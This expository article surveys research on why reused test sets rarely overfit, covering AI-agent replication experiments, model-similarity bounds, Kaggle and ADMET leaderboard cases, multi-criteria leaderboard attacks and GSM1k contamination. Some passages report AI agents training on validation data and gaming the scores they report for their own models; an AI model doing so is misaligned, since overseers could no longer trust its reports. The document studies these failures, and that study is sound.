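AI agents make a partial test possible, because a fresh copy of an agent has no information about an earlier copy's experiments. Bertran and colleagues used this in the study where Claude developed models for eight tasks while seeing its scores on a validation set. The validation set serves here as the reused test set. Whenever the first agent set a new record, the researchers did the following.

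1. A second agent read the first one's logs and code and condensed the recipe into a prompt of at most 64 or 32 tokens.
2. A third agent received only this prompt, the training data and some basic instructions. It had no validation data or scores and none of the first agent's code.
3. The third agent trained a model, and the researchers compared its validation score with the original.

One 63-token prompt for CIFAR-10 listed the type of network, the size of its layers, the learning rate and a few other settings. The prompts for language modelling were strings of abbreviations that only a specialist could read.

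With a 32-token prompt, the third agent scored at most 5% worse than the original, in relative terms, on 38 of the 41 records. Doubling the prompt to 64 tokens didn't increase that number. Two of the three failures were on ImageNet and one on CIFAR-10. Bertran and colleagues also further shortened the prompt for one language-modelling recipe. Although the recipe had about 30 non-standard settings, 16 tokens were enough to match its original performance. At eight tokens, the prompt no longer included the batch size and some other important settings, and performance fell sharply.

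The 5% margin is generous. If the original model is 94% accurate, a copy that is 89.3% accurate passes, although its error rate is almost twice as high. On some tasks, a copy could pass without any recipe. When the researchers left the prompt empty on six of the tasks, the third agent averaged 79.2% on a census task and 91.1% on judging the sentiment of film reviews. The best models from a related experiment on the same tasks scored 81.9% and 94.3%. The agent came within 4% of those scores with an empty prompt, so we learn little from high pass rates on these two tasks.

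The result is more convincing for a task based on artificial gene-expression data. Accuracy was 61.8% with an empty prompt, compared with 74.9% for the best model in the related experiment, and 32-token prompts passed for all four records. The prompt clearly supplied most of what the first agent had learned on this task.

### One bit per experiment

In the related experiment, Bertran and colleagues used a version of the Ladder that showed the first agent only whether each model had beaten the best so far. On all eight tasks, the final models did as well on the holdout set as those of agents that saw full scores, or slightly better. Seeing the exact scores apparently helped the agents little. Most of their choices were between quite different approaches, and a yes or no was enough to show which worked better.

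These runs also have much better guarantees. The researchers allowed at most 50 models and seven records per run. The first model always counts as a record, so the other six can fall among the remaining 49 in

$$\binom{49}{6} \approx 14 \text{ million}$$

ways, which corresponds to about 24 bits. For 5,000 validation examples, the simple bound is 4.7 points at the seventh record. A sharper one, which uses the fact that chance variation is smaller when accuracy is near 100%, gives margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points across the five classification tasks. The actual differences between validation and holdout accuracy were 0.0 to 1.9 points. Here, then, the theory comes close to explaining what happened, though only for short searches with almost no feedback.

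### Why the guarantee for short prompts is so loose

The same calculation gives a much weaker result for the prompts. Suppose the agent's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. The number of possible prompts with up to 32 tokens is then at most $50{,}000^{33}$, and with 5,000 validation examples and a 5% risk

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{33\ln 50{,}000 + \ln 40}{2\times 5{,}000}} = \sqrt{\frac{357.1+3.7}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.19.$$

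That is 19 points, about ten times the largest difference in the one-bit runs. It applies only to the copy of the original model.

The prompt counts as 515 bits, about as many as Arora and Zhang needed for ResNet-152. Their bound is tighter because their test set was ten times as large and the network's error rate was low.

The bound is as large as 19 points mainly because the calculation treats every string of 32 tokens as equally likely, including nonsense. Real prompts use a small set of familiar terms, and the more predictable a prompt is, the less information it contains. If each token carried only one bit, the bound would be about five points. Bertran and colleagues suggest using a language model to measure how predictable the prompts are, but how to do this properly is still an open question.

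A short description doesn't rule out slight overfitting either. Picking one of 30 settings takes less than five bits, yet when Fregonara and colleagues did this on a test set of 509 examples, it inflated accuracy by 1.8 points on average. Short descriptions can explain why benchmarks avoid severe overfitting, but on small test sets the remaining error can matter when models have similar scores.

### Gains that disappeared in the copy

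If short recipes explain the lack of overfitting, false gains should disappear when another agent works from only a short description. Bertran and colleagues tested this on the agents they had pushed to overfit by giving them the validation examples. The CIFAR-10 agent, for example, had only 200 validation examples, and a tenth of their labels were wrong.

The third agent tried to reproduce all 102 of their records, this time from prompts of up to 128 tokens. It fell more than 5% short of the validation score for all 38 overfitted records, but for only six of the other 64. Its scores followed the original's holdout performance rather than the inflated validation scores.

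The explanation predicts this result, but the test was easy to pass. The first agents had mostly overfitted by training on the validation examples. The third agent had no validation examples, and its instructions were to ignore any advice to use them, so it could not have overfitted this way even with a much longer prompt. The experiment shows that the method can detect this kind of cheating, but not that it can detect the subtler overfitting that comes from reacting to scores, because no clear case of that occurred in the study.

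### Test data that the agent already knows

Counting the bits in a prompt makes sense only if the prompt is the only source of information about the validation data. But most of the eight tasks use public datasets, and Claude may have memorized some of their questions and answers during its original training. A prompt of a few tokens could then lead Claude to use memorized information that the bit count leaves out.

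Comparing validation and holdout scores might not reveal that an agent had memorized the test data. For most of the tasks, Bertran and colleagues made the two sets by splitting the same public test data in half. An agent that had memorized one half would probably have memorized the other too, so both scores would be too high by a similar amount.

Bertran and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this happened. The agents improved gradually over many experiments instead of starting with their best model, and the copies got worse when the prompts became too short. The researchers also banned pretrained networks on ImageNet, which might have been trained on the test images. This evidence makes large-scale memorization less likely, but it doesn't rule out subtler help.

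Claude also knows the research literature, and that knowledge is harder to remove. Rip van Winkle must not know anything discovered after the test set appeared, but Claude has read about years of experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including which methods scored best. A CIFAR-10 prompt that mentions batch normalization in a single word relies on knowledge that researchers gained partly by reusing the same test images. The 32 tokens therefore measure what one agent added to existing knowledge, not everything the field has learned from the test set.

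The gene-expression task avoids both problems because a program generated its data for the experiment and there were no earlier results on it to read about. Prompts of 32 tokens worked there too, but it is only one artificial task. Bertran and colleagues recommend repeating the experiments on real data collected after the agent's training ended.

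## Do similar models and many-class tasks make overfitting harder?

Similar models and many-class tasks both make overfitting harder, but they can't fully explain why it is so rare. Models built for the same benchmark tend to be right and wrong on the same examples, so testing a thousand of them gives far fewer than a thousand independent chances for a model to score well by luck. This similarity also makes comparisons between models more precise than their separate scores. On a task with many classes, someone deliberately trying to overfit learns less from each random guess. But reused test sets have also shown little overfitting on two-class tasks and with varied models.

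### Models that make the same mistakes

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, define the similarity of two models as the probability that both are right or both are wrong on a random example. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, their similarity would depend only on their population accuracies $P_1$ and $P_2$:

$$s = P_1P_2 + (1-P_1)(1-P_2).$$

For two models with 75.6% accuracy, that is 0.63.

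Mania and colleagues compared all 2,145 pairs of 66 models from the ImageNet replication. They found an average similarity of 0.85, meaning that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images on average. If the models' mistakes had been unrelated, the average similarity would have been 0.62. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images. If each had 75.6% accuracy and their mistakes were unrelated, they would all be right on about one image in 100 million.

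Similar models can still differ in accuracy. If two models had a similarity of 0.85 and one were right on every image where they differ, it would be 15 points more accurate than the other.

### Counting the same bad luck only once

The union bound adds up every model's chance of a misleading score. For similar models, this sum overestimates the chance that at least one score is misleading, because a test set that happens to be easy raises all their scores together. Similarly, the chance that at least one of ten neighbours gets rained on is far less than ten times the chance for one.

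Mania and colleagues therefore use one model as a reference. Let $D_i$ be model $i$'s test accuracy minus its population accuracy. For any $t$ between 0 and $\varepsilon$,

$$\Pr(\text{some } D_i \ge \varepsilon) \le \Pr(D_1 \ge \varepsilon - t) + \sum_{i=2}^{k} \Pr(D_i \ge \varepsilon \text{ and } D_1 < \varepsilon - t).$$

The reference model counts in full, with a slightly stricter margin. Every other model counts only if its test accuracy exceeds its true accuracy by at least $t$ more than the reference model's does. This rarely happens when the two models differ on few images, so each extra model adds little to the total.

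For 50,000 images and models with 75.6% accuracy, the ordinary union bound guarantees with 95% confidence that the scores of up to 257,397 models are all within one percentage point of their population accuracies. If every pair of models has a similarity of at least 0.85, the refined bound allows about four times as many models. But because the margin of error depends on the logarithm of the number of models, a fourfold gain would shrink the margin for the original 257,397 models only from 1 point to about 0.95.

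The limit rises to about 100 million models under the stronger assumption that every model gets the easy images right and that the models' mistakes on the rest are unrelated. In reality, the models also share mistakes on the harder images, and Mania and colleagues expect this would raise the limit further.

When researchers react to scores, the number of possible models soon exceeds 100 million, because two scores on 50,000 images already allow 2.5 billion possibilities for the third model. Mania and colleagues also have a theorem for this case, which can lower the worst-case bound after 1,000 scores from 33 points to 17. This requires that the possible models fall into no more clusters than about 32 scores could produce, and that each model differ from the centre of its cluster on at most about 11 images in 50,000. We can't tell whether ImageNet research meets these conditions, because the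 study measured similarity among the models people had built, not all those they might have built.

Mania and colleagues also looked at models from an automated search, which used earlier results to choose network designs for CIFAR-10. Twenty randomly selected designs averaged 96.8% accuracy and 97.5% similarity. Much of that similarity comes from high accuracy, since models this accurate would be 93.8% similar even if their mistakes were unrelated. Still, the refined bound allows about ten times as many of these models as the ordinary one.

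### Comparing two models on the same examples

Similarity does more to protect rankings than to protect individual scores. When two models are tested on the same images, those that both get right or both get wrong cancel out of the comparison. Only the remaining share, $1-s$, affects the difference between their scores. If the models are about equally accurate, the standard error of that difference is

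$$\sqrt{\frac{1-s}{n}}.$$

With 50,000 images, the standard error of the difference in accuracy between two models is 0.17 points at a similarity of 0.85 and 0.28 points at 0.62. A half-point lead is therefore nearly three standard errors for typical ImageNet models, but less than two for models with unrelated mistakes.

Yadav and Bottou used this argument to explain why the MNIST ranking held up so well on the lost digits. In their example, one classifier misreads 200 of 10,000 digits and another misreads 170. There are 40 digits that only the weaker classifier misreads and 10 that only the better one misreads. The better classifier therefore leads by 30 digits, with a standard error of $\sqrt{40+10}$, or about 7. This lead is more than four standard errors, so it remains convincing at 95% confidence even if it is one of 4,545 comparisons.

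The classifiers' individual error rates become unreliable much sooner. After 50 experiments, the 95% confidence interval for the weaker classifier is 2% ± 0.5%, which includes the better one's 1.7%. If the two classifiers' mistakes were unrelated, exactly one of them would be right on about 363 digits instead of 50. The same 30-digit lead would be only 1.6 standard errors, not quite enough for even a single comparison at 95% confidence.

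Testing models on the same examples doesn't solve the problem of adaptivity, though. The limit of 4,545 applies to comparisons planned in advance, so a researcher who builds new models in response to the scores can still exceed the margin.

### Why more classes slow an attacker down

The coin-toss attack relies on gains from luck, which shrink as the number of classes grows. On a two-class test with 10,000 images, a random submission gets 5,000 right on average and typically lands about 50 above or below that. With 1,000 classes, the average is 10 and the typical difference is only about 3. Learning that an answer is wrong also reveals less, since it identifies the right answer when there are two classes but leaves 999 possibilities when there are 1,000.

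Feldman and colleagues proved a limit for an attacker who knows nothing about the labels. With $m$ classes, $n$ test examples and $k$ submissions, the gain over random guessing is at most of order

$$\max\left\{\sqrt{\frac{k\ln n}{nm}},\ \frac{k\ln n}{n}\right\}.$$

While the square-root term is larger, the number of submissions needed for a given gain is proportional to the number of classes, so ten classes require five times as many submissions as two. Once the other term is larger, the bound no longer depends on the number of classes. For ImageNet, with 50,000 images and 1,000 classes, this happens after about five submissions. Feldman and colleagues describe an attack that comes close to this second limit, but it requires the test images and an impractical amount of computation.

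Their practical attack also submits random labels. It then picks the most probable label for each image, giving more weight to labels from submissions that scored well. In simulations, the number of submissions needed for a given gain grew roughly as $m^{1.2}$ or $m^{1.3}$, so ten times as many classes needed about 16 to 20 times as many submissions.

Real attackers can start from a trained model. Feldman and colleagues gave their attacker the predictions of an ordinary ImageNet network with 75.1% accuracy and tried three ways of using them.

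| How the attack used the network's predictions | Gain after 5,200 submissions |
|---|---|
| As a starting estimate of the probability of each label | 0.42 points |
| The same, but changing answers only on the 10,000 images where the network was least confident | 1.44 points |
| The same, but also choosing only between the network's top two guesses | 3.0 points |

For comparison, the coin-toss attack would gain about 10 points from 5,200 submissions on a two-class test with 50,000 images. ImageNet was clearly harder to overfit, but a good model removed much of the added difficulty. The network's top two guesses included the correct label for 85.3% of the images, so the attacker could treat a 1,000-class task almost as a two-class one. Feldman and colleagues therefore suggest counting only the examples that are hard to classify and the labels that are plausible for them. They also point out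 that such attacks take more sophistication, so a well-meaning researcher is less likely to carry one out by accident.

### Models that ordinary training can't produce

These attacks choose their answers label by label, which ordinary training can't do. A researcher can change the learning rate or add a layer, but can't choose to correct 40 particular test images without changing the rest. Recht and colleagues suggest that this limits overfitting. Normally, an algorithm fits the network to a fixed training set, and researchers discard settings that don't reach high training accuracy. Although a network's parameters can take an enormous number of values, this process may produce so few different models that all of their test scores are close to their population accuracies.

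If standard training can reach only a small set of models, we would expect those models to resemble each other. Recht and colleagues did find that convolutional networks shared many errors on CIFAR-10, but models could share errors for other reasons, such as ambiguous photographs. Nobody has counted the models that standard training can reach. Recht and colleagues say their experiments offer little evidence for preferring this explanation to the Ladder, in which researchers respond only to clear improvements.

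### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations overlap. For example, if training can reach only a few models, a short description is enough to pick out any of them. Mania and colleagues expect the full answer to combine several of the explanations. But the explanations lead to different predictions about when overfitting should get worse.

| Explanation | Overfitting should get worse when | Main evidence so far |
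|---|---|---|
| Researchers take little information from scores | they act on detailed scores, or their models need long descriptions | Short prompts were usually enough to reproduce the agents' models |
| Models are similar | models disagree on more examples | ImageNet and CIFAR-10 models agree more than their accuracy implies |
| Tasks have many classes | only two labels are plausible | Deliberate attacks gain less when there are more classes |
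| Training reaches few models | people can edit answers or combine models freely | Networks share many errors, but nobody has counted the reachable models |

The number of classes seems to matter least in ordinary research. Many Kaggle tasks have only two classes, yet Roelofs and colleagues found little substantial overfitting across the competitions they studied. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes to ImageNet's 1,000, but its replication showed no clearer signs of overfitting. In the tuning experiment by Fregonara and colleagues, a ten-class task and a two-class task with test sets of similar size had similar inflation, 1.1 and 1.3 points. The tasks differ in other ways, but a small difference makes sense because, when a model is mostly right, the luck in its score depends on how often it is wrong, not on how many wrong answers it could have given.

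Similarity between models is harder to rule out on Kaggle. Contestants use many kinds of model, which should reduce similarity, but they also share software and training data. Measuring it would require their individual predictions, which Roelofs and colleagues did not have. But similarity can hardly be the whole explanation. The level found on ImageNet lets a test set reliably evaluate four times as many models chosen in advance, while the worst case for adaptive testing involves exponentially many.

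Limited information is the broadest explanation, since it could apply to any task and any type of model. Bertran and colleagues found no visible overfitting when their agents reacted to scores, on both two-class sentiment and 1,000-class ImageNet. But the Ladder version of this explanation may not extend to benchmarks that report many separate scores. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) point out that many more submissions can then be the best at something, and each new winner reveals more about the test set. They prove that if users can weight the criteria as they like, the test set size needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria. It reaches the size needed for general adaptive testing once that number is proportional to the logarithm of the number of submissions. Overfitting should therefore be worse on such benchmarks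 if the main protection is researchers' habit of ignoring small gains, but not necessarily if it is the similarity of models.

To separate the explanations, researchers could have AI agents develop models against a test set small enough to overfit, say 500 examples, and compare their scores with those on 50,000 hidden examples from the same source. They would then vary one condition at a time:

- **Feedback:** the agents see exact scores, or only whether each model beats the best so far.
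- **Similarity:** the agents must keep to one type of network, or must use very different methods.
- **Classes:** the images stay the same, but the researchers merge 1,000 labels into ten or two.
- **Reachable models:** the agents may submit only the output of trained models, or may also edit individual answers.

The most important explanation should be the one whose condition changes the adaptivity gap most. Merging labels would also change the models' accuracy and similarity, so the researchers would have to measure how often models disagree in every run and compare runs with similar disagreement rates. The existing agent experiments vary the feedback, but their validation sets had at least 5,000 examples, and the agents overfitted too little under either kind of feedback for the comparison to be informative.

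## When does reusing a test set mislead?

Reusing a test set misleads mainly when the scores are noisy, or when some competitors tune on the test data and others don't. The leader of a Higgs boson competition fell to eighth place on the hidden data after tuning to the public score. In a large collection of automated tuning runs, about one in ten ended with a worse model than it started with. A team of drug researchers who deliberately tuned their models on public test sets reached the top three on 10 of 22 leaderboards, compared with 2 when they tuned honestly. In theory, leaderboards with many separate scores are also easier to overfit, but so far only deliberate attacks have shown this.

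### The Higgs boson competition

In 2014, physicists ran a Kaggle competition to find better ways of telling Higgs boson decays from other particle collisions. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin, 2020) describes the competition. Nearly 2,000 participants received 250,000 labeled simulated collisions, and the organizers kept more than half a million others for scoring. Lubos Motl's team finished first on the public leaderboard and eighth on the private one. The team said it had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score.

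Half a million collisions may seem too many to overfit, but the score depended on only some of them. Contestants had to select the collisions that they believed were Higgs decays. If $s$ is the expected number of real decays among the selected collisions and $b$ the expected number of others, the score was

$$\text{AMS} = \sqrt{2\left[(s+b+10)\ln\!\left(1+\frac{s}{b+10}\right)-s\right]} \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{b}}.$$

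The score is roughly the number of standard deviations by which the decays would stand out in a real experiment. Strict selections score best, so most of the test set has no effect on the score. A hypothetical selection with $s=250$ and $b=4{,}000$ would score 3.91. If the public data contained, by chance, 5% less background in that selection, the score would be 4.01. The winning score was 3.81 and the top ten were close together, so luck of this size could affect the ranking.

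Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin show how each team's score varied with the strictness of its selection. Motl's score had a sharp peak on the public data that was missing on the private data. The winner, Gabor Melis, had a flatter curve. Melis credited careful nested cross-validation, which tunes a model on some parts of the training data and checks it on others.

Eighth place out of nearly 2,000 is still very good. Overfitting changed the order among the top entries, where rank decided the prizes, but it didn't make a poor model look excellent. Testing on hidden data also revealed the overfitting. The organizers later released all 818,238 collisions, so later scores could no longer be checked on hidden data. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin suspect that later claims of scores well above 3.81 are mostly due to overfitting.

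The top entry on a leaderboard can also rank lower on new data without having overfitted. *MS MARCO* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) analyzed a leaderboard for search engines that scored entries on 5,793 public queries, and every entry also ran on 45 hidden queries. The public leader's expected rank on the hidden queries was between third and sixth, depending on the metric and the labels. With 45 queries, chance alone can easily reorder close competitors. The leader's developers had submitted only twice, while the most active group had submitted 12 times, so Craswell and colleagues doubt that overfitting was the cause. They also warn that a whole field can overfit even if each group submits rarely, because groups share code and build on whatever scored well.

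### When tuning does harm

A fall in rank doesn't tell us whether tuning made the model itself worse. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured this directly for programs that try many hyperparameter settings and keep the one with the lowest validation error. Let $\lambda^*_t$ be the setting that the program prefers after $t$ trials. Its overtuning is

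$$\text{test}(\lambda^*_t) - \min_{t' \le t}\,\text{test}(\lambda^*_{t'}),$$

where "test" is the error on new data. A positive value means that the program had already found a better setting and replaced it with one that only looked better. That is a strong Goodhart effect, though it may be tiny.

To compare overtuning across tasks, Schneider and colleagues divide it by the largest improvement the program achieved over its first setting. Suppose the first setting has an error of 20%, and the program later finds one with 15% but finishes with one at 16%. It has lost one of the five points it gained, so its relative overtuning is 0.2. If it finishes at 21%, the figure is 1.2. Any value above 1 means that tuning made the model worse.

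Schneider and colleagues calculated this for seven public collections of tuning runs. They excluded the 38.5% of runs in which tuning never improved the test score by at least 0.001, because the ratio is unreliable when there is so little to gain. Of the remaining runs, about 60% had no overtuning, 70% had a relative value below 0.1, and about 10% had a value above 1. Part of the measured overtuning is probably noise, because the test errors were estimated from finite samples and the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low.

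One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others it affected more than half the runs. For one of those two, researchers had varied the amount of data and tried 500 settings per run, so we can see the effect of dataset size. Schneider and colleagues fitted a regression to these runs, and the table shows its estimates of how far validation accuracy exceeded test accuracy at the end.

| Model | 100 validation examples | 1,000 validation examples |
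|---|---|---|
| Elastic Net (a simple linear method) | 3.0 points | 0.5 points |
| CatBoost (a flexible method using decision trees) | 5.1 points | 2.5 points |

The larger datasets also had ten times as much training data, so the size of the validation set may not explain the whole difference. Repeated cross-validation, which averages the scores from 25 splits of the data, reduced the gap by about 2.8 points.

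These runs also help answer whether a search that uses earlier scores to choose its next setting does more harm than a random one, which Fregonara and colleagues left open. Schneider and colleagues compared random search with two programs that use earlier scores this way. The two programs were slightly more likely to overtune, but when they did, the relative loss was about a quarter smaller. One of them also found settings that did significantly better on new data. Using earlier scores is therefore not necessarily more harmful than choosing at random, at least over the 250 trials in this comparison.

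In two of the collections, overtuning was worse on two-class tasks than on tasks with more classes. That fits the theory that many classes make overfitting harder, but the two kinds of task used different metrics, which could also explain the difference.

### When only one competitor tunes on the test set

Fregonara and colleagues found that rankings hardly changed when every model was tuned on the test set, but often changed when only one was. Published models differ in whether they were tuned on the data used to score them. For example, the developers of the language model RoBERTa kept the version that scored best on a development set and reported its score on that same set. A new model tuned on separate data is at a disadvantage when compared with that score.

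*An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting* (Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters on real leaderboards. Drug developers want to predict a molecule's ADMET properties, such as whether the body will absorb it, how quickly the body will break it down and whether it is toxic. The Therapeutics Data Commons, an open data platform, runs 22 ADMET leaderboards, and anyone can download the test answers.

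Koleiev and colleagues built two versions of their own models. For the honest version, they chose the molecular features and hyperparameters by cross-validation on the training data. For the other, they deliberately chose them using the test data. The table shows some of the results. The test set sizes are a fifth of the dataset sizes listed in *A Systematic Evaluation of Co-folding Model Representations for Small-Molecule Learning* (2026).

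| Property | Test molecules (approx.) | Honest score | Test-tuned score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown by the enzyme CYP2D6 | 133 | 0.684 | 0.757 | 10 → 1 |
| Passage through intestinal cells (lower is better) | 181 | 0.288 | 0.269 | 7 → 2 |
| Entry into the brain | 410 | 0.923 | 0.938 | 2 → 1 |
| Distribution in the body | 226 | 0.495 | 0.491 | 11 → 13 |
| Share of a dose that reaches the blood | 128 | 0.674 | 0.715 | 21 → 21 |

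Of the 22 leaderboards, the test-tuned models came first on five and reached the top three on ten, while the models not tuned on the test set reached the top three on two. The test-tuned models didn't always have an advantage, as the last two rows show.

It is also unclear how much of the advantage was luck. The platform puts molecules with different core structures into the training and test sets, so tuning on the test set may have picked settings that work better on unfamiliar structures, and some of the gain might carry over to new molecules. Koleiev and colleagues had no fresh test molecules to check this.

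Koleiev and colleagues also found the problem in two real entries by the same developer. A mistaken function call had reshuffled all the data before tuning, so some test molecules ended up in the validation sets. After the team corrected the mistake and reevaluated the models, one fell from first place to third and the other from second to eighth.

The audit covered the ten models that held top-three positions, and only three passed every check. Several of the others failed because their code was missing or wouldn't run, so we can't tell how many owed their rank to tuning on the test set. The audit also comes partly from Receptor.AI, a company that presents its own ADMET models as an example of good practice. That is a reason for some caution, although the corrected rankings don't depend on those models.

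### Many ways to be the best

The Ladder reveals little because a single score can clearly improve only a few times. But many benchmarks score several tasks separately, and users weight the scores according to their needs. Allouah and Duchi illustrate the consequences with three models and two tasks, where lower scores are better.

| Model, in order of arrival | Task 1 | Task 2 | Equal weights | Task 2 only |
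|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If the tasks are weighted equally, the second model sets a record and the third doesn't. But for someone who cares only about task 2, the third model is the best by 0.3. A leaderboard that serves both users has to reveal something about all three models.

Allouah and Duchi ask how many test examples, $n$, a benchmark needs to report the best score accurately under any weighting. For $k$ adaptive submissions and $d$ criteria, at a fixed accuracy and confidence, the worst-case answer is

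$$n \text{ is of order } \begin{cases} \log k & \text{if } d \text{ is fixed,} \\ \sqrt{k} & \text{if } d \text{ is at least a constant times } \log k. \end{cases}$$

For a million submissions, the natural logarithm is about 14 and the square root is 1,000, a large difference even though the formula leaves out constants. The square root applies to general adaptive testing, so with enough criteria, publishing only the best scores no longer gives real protection.

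The proof starts from a long list of score profiles like the three in the table, each of which beats all the earlier ones under some weighting. The length of such a list can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. The attacker submits models with these profiles in order, shifting each model's scores slightly, by an amount that depends on the answer to a question about the test data. Each model is the best so far under its own weighting, so the leaderboard has to publish its score, and the shift reveals the answer. The attacker can then use that answer to choose the next question.

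Limiting the weightings helps a lot. If users can compare models on only one task at a time and a new record must lower the error by at least 0.1, each task's error can fall from 1 to 0 in at most ten steps. Ten tasks then allow at most 101 profiles in the list, counting the first. The square root would then apply only if the number of criteria were of order $k$, instead of $\log k$.

Allouah and Duchi tested whether the danger is more than theoretical by attacking saved results from four language model benchmarks. They split each benchmark's questions into a reused set and a held-out set.

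1. They picked two existing models with different strengths, using a third set of questions.
2. They submitted thousands of "routers", which sent each question to one of the two models at random.
3. They combined the routers that had scored well into a final router by majority vote, as in Blum and Hardt's coin-toss attack.

With single-score feedback, the attacker saw a router's overall score only if it set a new record. With Pareto feedback, the attacker saw a router's separate task scores unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on one. The table covers 250 trials per benchmark. The gap is the largest difference during a trial between the best published score and the best score on the held-out questions, and nine out of ten trials stayed within the figure shown. A false winner is a final router that beat every real model on the reused questions but not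 on the held-out ones.

| Benchmark | Gap, Pareto feedback | Gap, single score | False winners, Pareto feedback | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 10.5 points | 7.2 points | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 4.6 points | 2.0 points | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 11.9 points | 3.5 points | 100% | 61% |
| Average | 8.4 points | 4.1 points | 95% | 49% |

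No final router came first on the held-out questions in any trial. Even single-score feedback produced many false winners, because it revealed every new record, however small. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than 0.5 points on HELM Capabilities, the rate of false winners fell to 8% with a single score but only to 67% with Pareto feedback. Larger margins would reduce the rate further but also hide some real progress.

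These were deliberate attacks, with 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others, so Allouah and Duchi did not measure overfitting in ordinary development. But their results limit what we can infer from ImageNet and most Kaggle competitions, where researchers mainly competed on one overall score.

### AI agents that search on their own

An AI agent can run more experiments in a day than most researchers could by hand, which gives it more chances to overfit. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turned 75 old Kaggle competitions into a test for such agents. In the experiments, an agent had up to 24 hours per competition to develop a model. It could check its submission's format but received no test scores, so it had to compare its models on labelled data that it had set aside itself. The final submission earned a medal if it would have ranked high enough on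 Kaggle's private leaderboard.

An agent with misleading validation scores may submit the wrong model. *AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on improving these agents, cites experiments by Toledo and colleagues at Meta (2025) that measured the effect. Choosing final submissions by hidden test score instead of validation score raised the share of attempts that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. *AIRA_2* gives two causes for the gap: agents sometimes game the scores they report for their own models, and they use the same validation data to guide the search and to choose the winner.

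But the gap isn't a direct measure of overfitting, because someone who chooses by test score also benefits from luck in the test set. They would win extra medals even if the validation scores were unbiased and merely noisy. Chan and colleagues found that an agent using OpenAI's o1-preview won a medal in 16.9% of single attempts. With eight separate attempts at each competition, the chance of at least one medal was 34.1%. Picking the best attempt afterwards would therefore double the medal rate, even though no attempt had used another's validation scores.

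The agents that Bertran and colleagues studied showed almost no such gap when they saw only their scores, and overfitted only when they had the validation data. On MLE-bench, agents control their own validation, so a programming error or a shortcut can look like progress. This may explain why the two studies' results differ, but the studies also used different tasks and agents. A fairer comparison would be to run the same agents on MLE-bench twice, once with their own validation scores and once with scores researchers calculate on data the agents can't access.

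## Does the finding extend to language model benchmarks?

The finding extends only partly to language models. In 2024, the leading models did about as well on newly written school mathematics problems as on the public ones, but other models scored up to eight points lower on the new problems. Rankings are also less reliable than in the ImageNet era, because developers prepare their models for the tests to different degrees. When researchers prepared 61 models equally for each of 24 benchmarks, the rankings agreed much better across benchmarks. Adaptive overfitting may contribute to these problems, but nobody has measured it separately. There is stronger evidence for two other causes: test questions in the training data and training on material that resembles the test.

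### No shared training set

Everyone who competed on ImageNet or SQuAD could train on the same public examples. Language models instead start with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, mostly from the web. Each developer chooses its own text and often keeps the choice secret. Test questions also circulate on the web, so they can end up in the training data by accident.

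One of the main explanations for why ImageNet models overfitted so little is that researchers learn little about a test set from scores. This explanation is weaker for language models, because their training data may include a web page with the questions and answers, which reveals the whole test set.

A high score on a language model benchmark can therefore mislead for several reasons:

- **Contamination:** the training data contain test questions or answers. The model may recall answers that it couldn't have worked out, so its accuracy should fall on new questions.
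- **Training on the test task:** the developer trains on similar material, such as other multiple-choice questions. The model really does get better at this kind of question, so new questions of the same kind won't reveal the practice.
- **Selective reporting:** the developer tests several versions and publishes only the best score. Any luck in that score disappears on a retest.
- **Adaptive overfitting:** the developer uses test scores to decide what to build next. Accuracy should fall on new questions, as it does with contamination.

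Selective reporting is, strictly speaking, a simple form of adaptive overfitting, but it should be considered separately because a leaderboard can prevent it by publishing every score. Contamination is harder to prevent. Developers often search their training data for exact copies of test questions, but *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of shortcuts that AI agents take, cites work showing that these searches miss paraphrased questions.

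### New school mathematics problems

GSM8K is a set of 8,500 word problems that OpenAI published in 2021, with about 1,300 of them in the test set. Solving them takes only basic arithmetic, usually in several steps. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) followed the example of the ImageNet replication and commissioned 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k.

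1. Writers saw three GSM8K problems of a given difficulty, measured by the number of steps, and wrote new ones to match. They used no language models.
2. Other workers solved each problem without seeing the intended answer. If the answers differed, the researchers threw the problem out. About a third of the 2,108 original problems failed this check.
3. After a final quality review, the researchers dropped some problems so that the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, because models find big numbers harder.

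People could hardly tell the old and new problems apart. When 19 workers tried to pick the one new problem out of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a timed test, 14 workers solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes. The group was too small to detect a slight difference in difficulty, but there was no sign that the new problems were harder.

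The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems in almost every size and version. Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama showed the same pattern more weakly. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did slightly better on the new problems. For a model that solves 60% of the problems, the difference between its scores on two test sets of this size has a standard deviation of about two points, so chance is unlikely to explain the largest drops.

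Harder problems would normally lower strong models' scores less than weak models' scores, so the best models' stable scores alone wouldn't rule out a difference in difficulty. But Zhang and colleagues also compared models with similar GSM8K scores and found that some dropped while others didn't, which a difference in difficulty can't easily explain.

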